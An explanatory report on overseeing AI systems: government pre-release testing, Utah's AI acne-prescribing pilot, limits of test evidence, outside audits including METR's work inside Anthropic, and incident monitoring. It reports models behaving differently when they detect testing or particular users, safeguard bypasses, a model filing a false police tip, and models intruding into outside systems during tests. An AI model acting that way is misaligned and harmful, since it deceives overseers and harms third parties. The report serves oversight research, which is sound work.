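Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's technology department, also tests models before release by agreement with developers, but it cannot block a release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers routinely got around the safeguards they tried, and said other models had the same weakness. Anthropic released the model. The tests gave the developer and the public useful information, but neither government had to decide whether the weakness was acceptable.

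### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has to decide whether an AI system can be used, at least when the system would do work that the state reserves for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how a company can apply for a temporary relaxation of the rules for one product. Outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical licensing board review medical proposals, and most applicants revise their proposals several times. The company can suggest safety benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. Both must sign the final agreement, and the office can end it at any time.

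On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Patients submit pictures of their face and a medical history, and the app scores the acne by severity (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. If a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, the AI must block them or pass them to a human.

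*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's own description is stricter in places. It requires two physicians to approve each early prescription independently, and later monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, a company must show that physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the AI missed no "hard stops", the rules that require it to block a patient or hand the case to a human.

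The table gives the chance that the reviewing physicians see an error of a given frequency at least once. It assumes they recognise every error they see, which is optimistic.

| Stage | Error in 1 of 20 patients | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, all reviewed before treatment | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| Next 400 patients, all reviewed afterwards | Over 99% | 98% | 33% |
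| Next 1,000 patients, with a 10% sample reviewed | 99% | 63% | 10% |

In the first stage, physicians can catch common mistakes before a patient gets the wrong cream, so their review protects patients as well as testing the system. They learn little about whether patients improve, because acne treatments take weeks to work. Physicians who see only the photographs and answers given to the AI also cannot know what the patient left out.

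The second stage covers more patients, so it is much more likely to reveal an error that affects one in 100. The patient may already be using the cream by the time of the review, but reviewers can also start to learn how treatment turned out. Patients have weekly check-ins, and those who do not improve move to a human clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

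Sampling in the third stage works well for catching sudden, widespread errors. If a software update made the AI err in one case out of ten, a sample of 30 cases would include at least one error 96% of the time. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare errors, because physicians who review 10% of cases never see nine out of ten such errors.

The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than any of the three reviews, because it limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has found. A patient who gets the wrong cream may have sore skin for a few weeks. The AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

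The 95% agreement rule is harder to interpret, as an earlier Utah pilot showed. In it, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in its first five months, though the sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the data. That rate would fail a 95% test, but according to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two good doctors agree on only nine cases in ten, even an excellent AI could fall short of 95%. An AI could also pass the test while making the same mistakes as the doctors.

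The state's own medical licensing board also opposed Doctronic's pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it in April 2026. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot but tightened it by dropping two drugs from the list and changing the rule for moving beyond full physician review. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, and now it needs 250 within each group of medicines.

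Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts argue that an AI prescriber should meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who go through years of training and exams first. Utah responds that it needs a pilot to gather evidence on whether its rules should change, which makes Nolla's first patients part of the test. The state's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), says that Utah does not endorse the product.

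### What a clean record can prove

The change from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 per group reflects a limit on all testing. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p and a reviewer runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewer sees none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, because at any higher rate the reviewer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

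Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The system may be much safer than that, but the results are still consistent with up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million clean tests. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If the AI got them all right, the upper bound would be about 300 errors per million.

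Only cases that test for a given error count towards n. If ten of Utah's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, a perfect record on hard stops rests on ten tests. The exact bound for ten clean tests is 26% (3/n slightly overstates it when n is this small), so the AI could still be missing a quarter of the patients it should hand over. Similarly, 250 clean prescriptions spread over many kinds of medicine are weak evidence about any one kind. If all 250 were for the same kind, the bound for that kind would be 1.2%.

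The tests must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to a thousand. The bound covers only failures that turn up by chance, not those an attacker searches for and then repeats.

Reviewers can find faults faster if they test where they suspect a weakness. Twenty asthma cases would probably have exposed the triage tool's fault sooner than several hundred ordinary arrivals. But a reviewer who picks the hardest cases learns little about how often the system fails overall, and cannot pick cases for a weakness that nobody suspects.

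### When real use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. Otherwise, even a million tests without a failure may provide little evidence about what will happen to users.

Developers keep changing their systems after approval. Under Utah's agreement, Nolla must follow the plan the state approved, and all parties must sign any amendment. The EU's rules will require a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system keeps learning and its provider set out the change in advance. In the United States, developers of frontier models do not have to submit an updated model for another 30 days of testing.

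Users also behave differently from testers. In an experiment called RealityTest, UK AISI tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI, using questions written by people. When asked directly, the text models disclosed it between 8% and 92% of the time. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A reviewer who used a narrow set of questions could easily have ranked the models wrongly.

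The same problem will arise if Nolla expands its service to younger patients. Fadul told KSL that the company hopes to treat patients as young as 13 one day. A good record with adults would be weak evidence that the AI is safe for teenagers.

Testing is also difficult because a model may respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, an August 2026 study from the non-profit AI lab Transluce, by changing the user's identity and keeping the tasks the same. They ran Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's e-mail address, and added a short note on the user's name and background.

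The researchers used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; invented people with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. Each task had 100 items per identity.

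The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. The share of answers it reasoned about first rose by 4 points when it was predicting its behaviour and by 10 points on the borderline requests. Its refusal rate was about the same.

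The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the result for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help.

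The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In a full run on another model, GLM-5.2, the largest shift came with the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th. A reviewer therefore can't solve the problem by keeping a few famous names out of the tests.

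None of this shows that models hide dangerous abilities from safety testers. Zhong and colleagues did not test for that, and they describe the behaviour they found as not obviously harmful so far. A shift of one or two points would also rarely change the result of a review. The bigger concern for reviewers is that the shifts are hard to notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some older models often mentioned who the user was in that reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, though their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

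Models can also recognise a test from its content. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to a test for political flattery, which its evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", by saying it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). Researchers from the MATS training programme and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested this ability on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

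Testers can make their tests more realistic by using ordinary names and e-mail addresses, which takes almost no effort, and by building tests from real requests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to go further and sample what a model does when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Krywko quotes both in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The two methods suit different stages, since tests can look for dangers that have not yet appeared, and samples of real use can show whether the tests were accurate. A reviewer with 30 days before a release has no public use to sample, but the developer could provide records of how the model behaved when the developer's own staff used it.

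## Audits by outside evaluators

An audit is an examination by someone independent of the audited organisation, against stated criteria and with access to non-public evidence. A consultant who helped design the safeguards can't audit them because they aren't independent, and a professor who tests a public chatbot isn't auditing its maker because they see only public evidence. A government tester with 30 days before a release mostly examines the model. An auditor can also examine the company, including who can switch off the model's safeguards and how managers responded to the last bad test result.

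In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments of AI relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that did share internal information usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw. These developers could also heavily influence the timing and scope of the assessments and what was published.

### Where findings get lost

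Suppose the developer of the hospital's triage tool hires an auditor. They first have to agree on the audit's scope. The developer wants to check average accuracy, where the tool does well, while the auditor wants to count missed emergencies for each type of medical complaint. The developer can always hire someone else, so it will often get the scope it wants. Lawmakers can also narrow the scope. New York City requires audits of hiring software to check for bias by sex and race, but not whether the software picks good workers.

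The developer then decides which version of the tool the auditor gets, for how long, and with which records. It may have legitimate reasons to limit access, since patient records are confidential and auditors get hacked too. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an auditor can't find the asthma fault if the records leave out patients who ended up at another hospital.

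The evaluators then run tests and conduct interviews. Tests can also be unreliable, because models can act differently when they detect that they are being tested. Interviews depend on what people dare to say, and an engineer who noticed the asthma cases may keep quiet if a manager sits in.

The auditor can also soften the draft without anyone asking, and has a reason to if it hopes for another contract next year. For example, it might change "The tool misses asthma emergencies" to "performance on respiratory complaints could be strengthened".

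The developer usually reads the draft audit report before the public does. This is fair because auditors make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors. But a company can call an unwelcome judgement a factual error and keep arguing until the auditor's budget runs out.

The contract may allow the auditor to publish the full report, a one-page summary or nothing. Redacting the report can protect patients and trade secrets, but it can also remove the most important figure. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, even when the public gets a shorter version.

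The developer may then announce that it has fixed the asthma fault. Unless the auditor retests the tool, the hospital has only the developer's word for it. The tool also keeps changing, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings to lapse when an important assumption stops being true.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have measured how much auditors favour the clients who pay them, though in audits of factories rather than of AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

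*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers also repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

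Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

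Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Gujarat later wrote random assignment into its audit rules.

The finding about payment applies most directly to AI, because an evaluator who depends on developers for the next contract has the same incentive as the Gujarat auditors did. Back-checks could also work for AI. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an auditor's tests, or reread a sample of the logs behind a conclusion. The auditor would have to be careful throughout the audit because they wouldn't know which parts would be checked.

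Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough similar auditors to shuffle among them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can assess them. An evaluation team may also need weeks to learn one developer's systems. Much of an AI audit is also a judgement about whether a safeguard is good enough, on which two honest teams may disagree, whereas anyone with the right equipment can repeat a smokestack reading and compare it with a legal limit.

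The plants also faced a regulator that could order them to close, and more accurate reports reduced pollution because that regulator read them. In most places, an AI developer with a bad audit risks little more than embarrassment. The researchers changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show whether any one change, such as central payment, would have worked alone.

### Four levels of assurance

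Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports, given what the auditor saw and what they had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can believe |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The system behaved as reported, if the company supplied the right system and described it truthfully |
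| AAL-2 | Sees more private evidence, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's practices broadly match its claims, though a careful deception could have succeeded |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer things for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The conclusions would probably survive some errors and omissions in what the company said |
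| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to exclude deception about anything important | The company did not mislead the auditor in a way that would change the conclusions |

The best AI audits at the start of 2026 reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues want audits of all frontier AI to reach at least that level, and audits of the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The levels rate the evidence behind an audit, not the company, though advertisers will be tempted to blur the distinction. A developer could do badly in an AAL-2 audit or well in an AAL-1 audit.

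Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the model being tested is the one the company's staff use, that nobody has edited the logs, and that no undeclared model is training in another data centre. Proving that no undeclared model exists is much harder than inspecting a declared one. An auditor could in principle compare a company's declared training runs with tamper-proof records of what all its chips had been doing, much as a financial auditor compares the books with the bank statements, but the technology for keeping such records is immature.

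The auditor would also need to see the developer's most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive to share and give the auditor a summary or an analysis. The auditor would have to trust that system, which is a problem if the developer built it. Even with perfect tools, audits would need many specialists with lasting access to each company, and the profession is too young to have them.

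### A pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, covering 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change considerably in the coming months.

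The companies had no approval rights over the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four in the report started and then dropped out.

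Companies could also redact or anonymise private details, and METR noted these changes only when it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

A good auditor leaves out claims that the evidence doesn't support, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, because customers and legislators would like to know which of the four developers takes the most care. METR explains that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and how hard it pushed back on redactions. An auditor that takes no fees can still depend on the companies it audits, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

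### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next large exercise was a deeper study of one company, Anthropic. METR set out to estimate how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the increase is due to AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was carried out. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

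METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did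 not explain it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't see much of what persuaded them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it would probably not settle the matter.

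The agreement let Anthropic redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the pilot had to rely much more on METR's judgment about which redactions to mention.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check from the audit midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

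The access given for this assessment went well beyond AAL-1. The assessment falls short of a full AAL-2 audit because it addresses one question about Anthropic and does not examine most of the company's safety practices.

### Just under two

The access was most clearly useful in a dispute over wording. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the public version of the August report, in which Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

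METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

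The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence, read the published report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

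METR's official position was more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review may have contributed to the announcement, though Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

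In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's updated review did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave private evidence out of the report. By the autumn, METR was inside the company and could examine much more of that evidence itself.

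All of this became public only because an outsider could read both versions of the August report. But that took nearly three months, and in the meantime the public had only Anthropic's wording.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

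Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun doing this with METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. An evaluator can therefore publish an alarming conclusion but may have to leave out some of the findings that support it.

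Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the arrangement mainly on grounds of confidentiality. The company says that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive, and that some evidence would help malicious actors. It hopes that showing evaluators this material will let them understand its systems as well as it does. It says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

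Anthropic described its redactions in the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real concern, because a detailed account of how Anthropic had doubled its pace would help every rival, including the less careful ones. But the argument also suits Anthropic, since the information is worth a lot of money and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. It's hard to say which way the redactions tilt the public's impression, because evidence of rapid progress might alarm legislators but please investors.

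The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, and praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation. But Mowshowitz also wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Legislators could then read the evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it, provided they keep it confidential.

Others doubt that evaluators who work inside a company will stay independent of it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that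 an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Banking offers some evidence that embedded evaluators can become loyal to the companies they examine. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's team reported in 2009 that supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one person told the team they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. This happened even though the supervisors had legal authority and did not need the banks' permission to enter.

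METR's conduct in the autumn is some evidence that evaluators can work inside a company without becoming loyal to it. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, it told the public that the company had understated an important figure and had held back most of the best evidence. But eleven weeks may be too short for loyalty to develop, and a loyal evaluator might drop a line of inquiry without any reader noticing. Rotating staff would help, as would the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for people who move between developers and auditors.

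METR is also better able than most to walk away, because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its weak point is access. Gyges's complaint about authority seems more serious than the one about friendships, because METR could hire evaluators with no friends at Anthropic and Anthropic could still ask them to leave. Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports.

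### Staff who can speak to auditors

Documents rarely tell an auditor which safeguard the engineers privately consider useless. People do, if they think it is safe to talk.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

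The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. That summer, METR had investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

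Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company that lets auditors in still needs rules about who may share what information, and an employee can break such a rule with good intentions. But the effect on the next audit doesn't depend much on who was right. An OpenAI engineer who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that one of them blames conversations with an auditor, will probably be careful about what they say to METR.

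A developer could reduce this fear by stating in writing, before an audit starts, that staff may tell the auditor anything within its scope and may speak without a manager present. It could also agree to explain its case to an independent director before disciplining anyone over such a conversation. The auditor could report how many interviews it requested and how many it got, which would give readers some indication of its access to staff even if the interviews stayed secret.

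### A duty to audit, and who audits the auditors

Everything METR did in 2026 depended on the companies' consent, and the White House accord, under which developers promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, under SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law is the first of its kind in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers subject to it can't silently withdraw halfway through, as the companies in METR's pilot could. Auditors can also hire and train people more confidently when they know the work will recur every year.

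A legal duty to hold audits doesn't ensure that auditors report honestly. Audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, and under the old system the auditors passed most of the plants that exceeded the particulate limit. In Illinois, honest reporting will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats part of their work.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body for that last task, an "auditor of auditors". This non-profit would set standards for AI audits, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government approval would distinguish it from the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, in which developers would help to certify their own auditors.

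The model for overseeing outside evaluators is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and can fine them or bar them from that work. In 39% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2024, the auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these were established firms that knew they might be inspected, and they worked to standards that accountants had refined for decades.

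An AI board would work with newer standards and inspect far fewer audits. With only a handful of large frontier developers each year, it could inspect every audit instead of a sample, and repeat some of the tests in each one.

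## Monitoring systems in use and reporting incidents

An auditor may spend a few weeks a year with a company, but the company's AI systems can cause harm at any time. Between audits, overseers depend on monitoring and on incident reports, which are notices to an authority or the public that a system caused harm or nearly did.

An event has to pass six steps before an agency acts on it. The system logs what it did, an automatic check flags the right entry, and a person reads and understands it. The company then decides whether the event counts as an incident and writes a report, and agency staff select that report for review. Serious events drop out at every step. If each step independently kept 80% of them, the agency would look into about a quarter.

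### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

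Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The tip did no known damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic called, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. A spam filter that wasn't Anthropic's had stopped it. Because the filter also kept detectives from reading the tip and wondering who had sent it, Anthropic was the only party likely to notice.

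Anthropic had a record of the event, since it later quoted the tip word for word. The failure came after the event was recorded. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms, so a monitor that checked only for broken instructions would have found none.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases from tests and from its staff's use of Claude. In some cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, or reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", briefed the White House and notified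 each agency.

Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request. The police department that received the tip identified itself publicly and complained about the delay. Telling the affected organisation gives the public a second source of information, which a confidential report to a regulator does not.

Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked all the described cases in testing. Anthropic already knew about these cases when it ran the test, so blocking them was the minimum to expect. The tip was a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to forbid.

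### Records that nobody searched

Monitoring can only find incidents in the records it covers. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have gone online. It later reported that the scan had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the omitted transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

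Records of ordinary use are less complete. A chatbot's developer may have the conversation but not know what the user did next. Some business customers sign contracts under which the developer stores nothing, often for good reasons such as patient confidentiality. Keeping every conversation for years would help investigators, but it would also expose more conversations to theft and to snooping by employees.

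### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 dangerous conversations and 99,999 harmless ones. Reviewers get about 100,000 alarms, of which roughly one in 1,000 is real.

In general, if a share p of conversations is dangerous, and the monitor flags a share s of the dangerous ones and a share f of the others, the chance that an alarm is real is

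ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Here p is 0.00001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, which gives about 0.001. The monitor is accurate by most standards, but dangerous conversations are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

At five minutes per alarm, the review would take about 8,300 hours. If the 10 million conversations all happened in one day, the company would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

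The usual remedy is a second, stricter check on the flagged conversations before anyone sees them. Suppose this check detects 90% of the dangerous conversations that reach it. Its usefulness then depends on how many false alarms it lets through.

| Arrangement | Alarms left for people | Real ones among them | Dangerous conversations missed |
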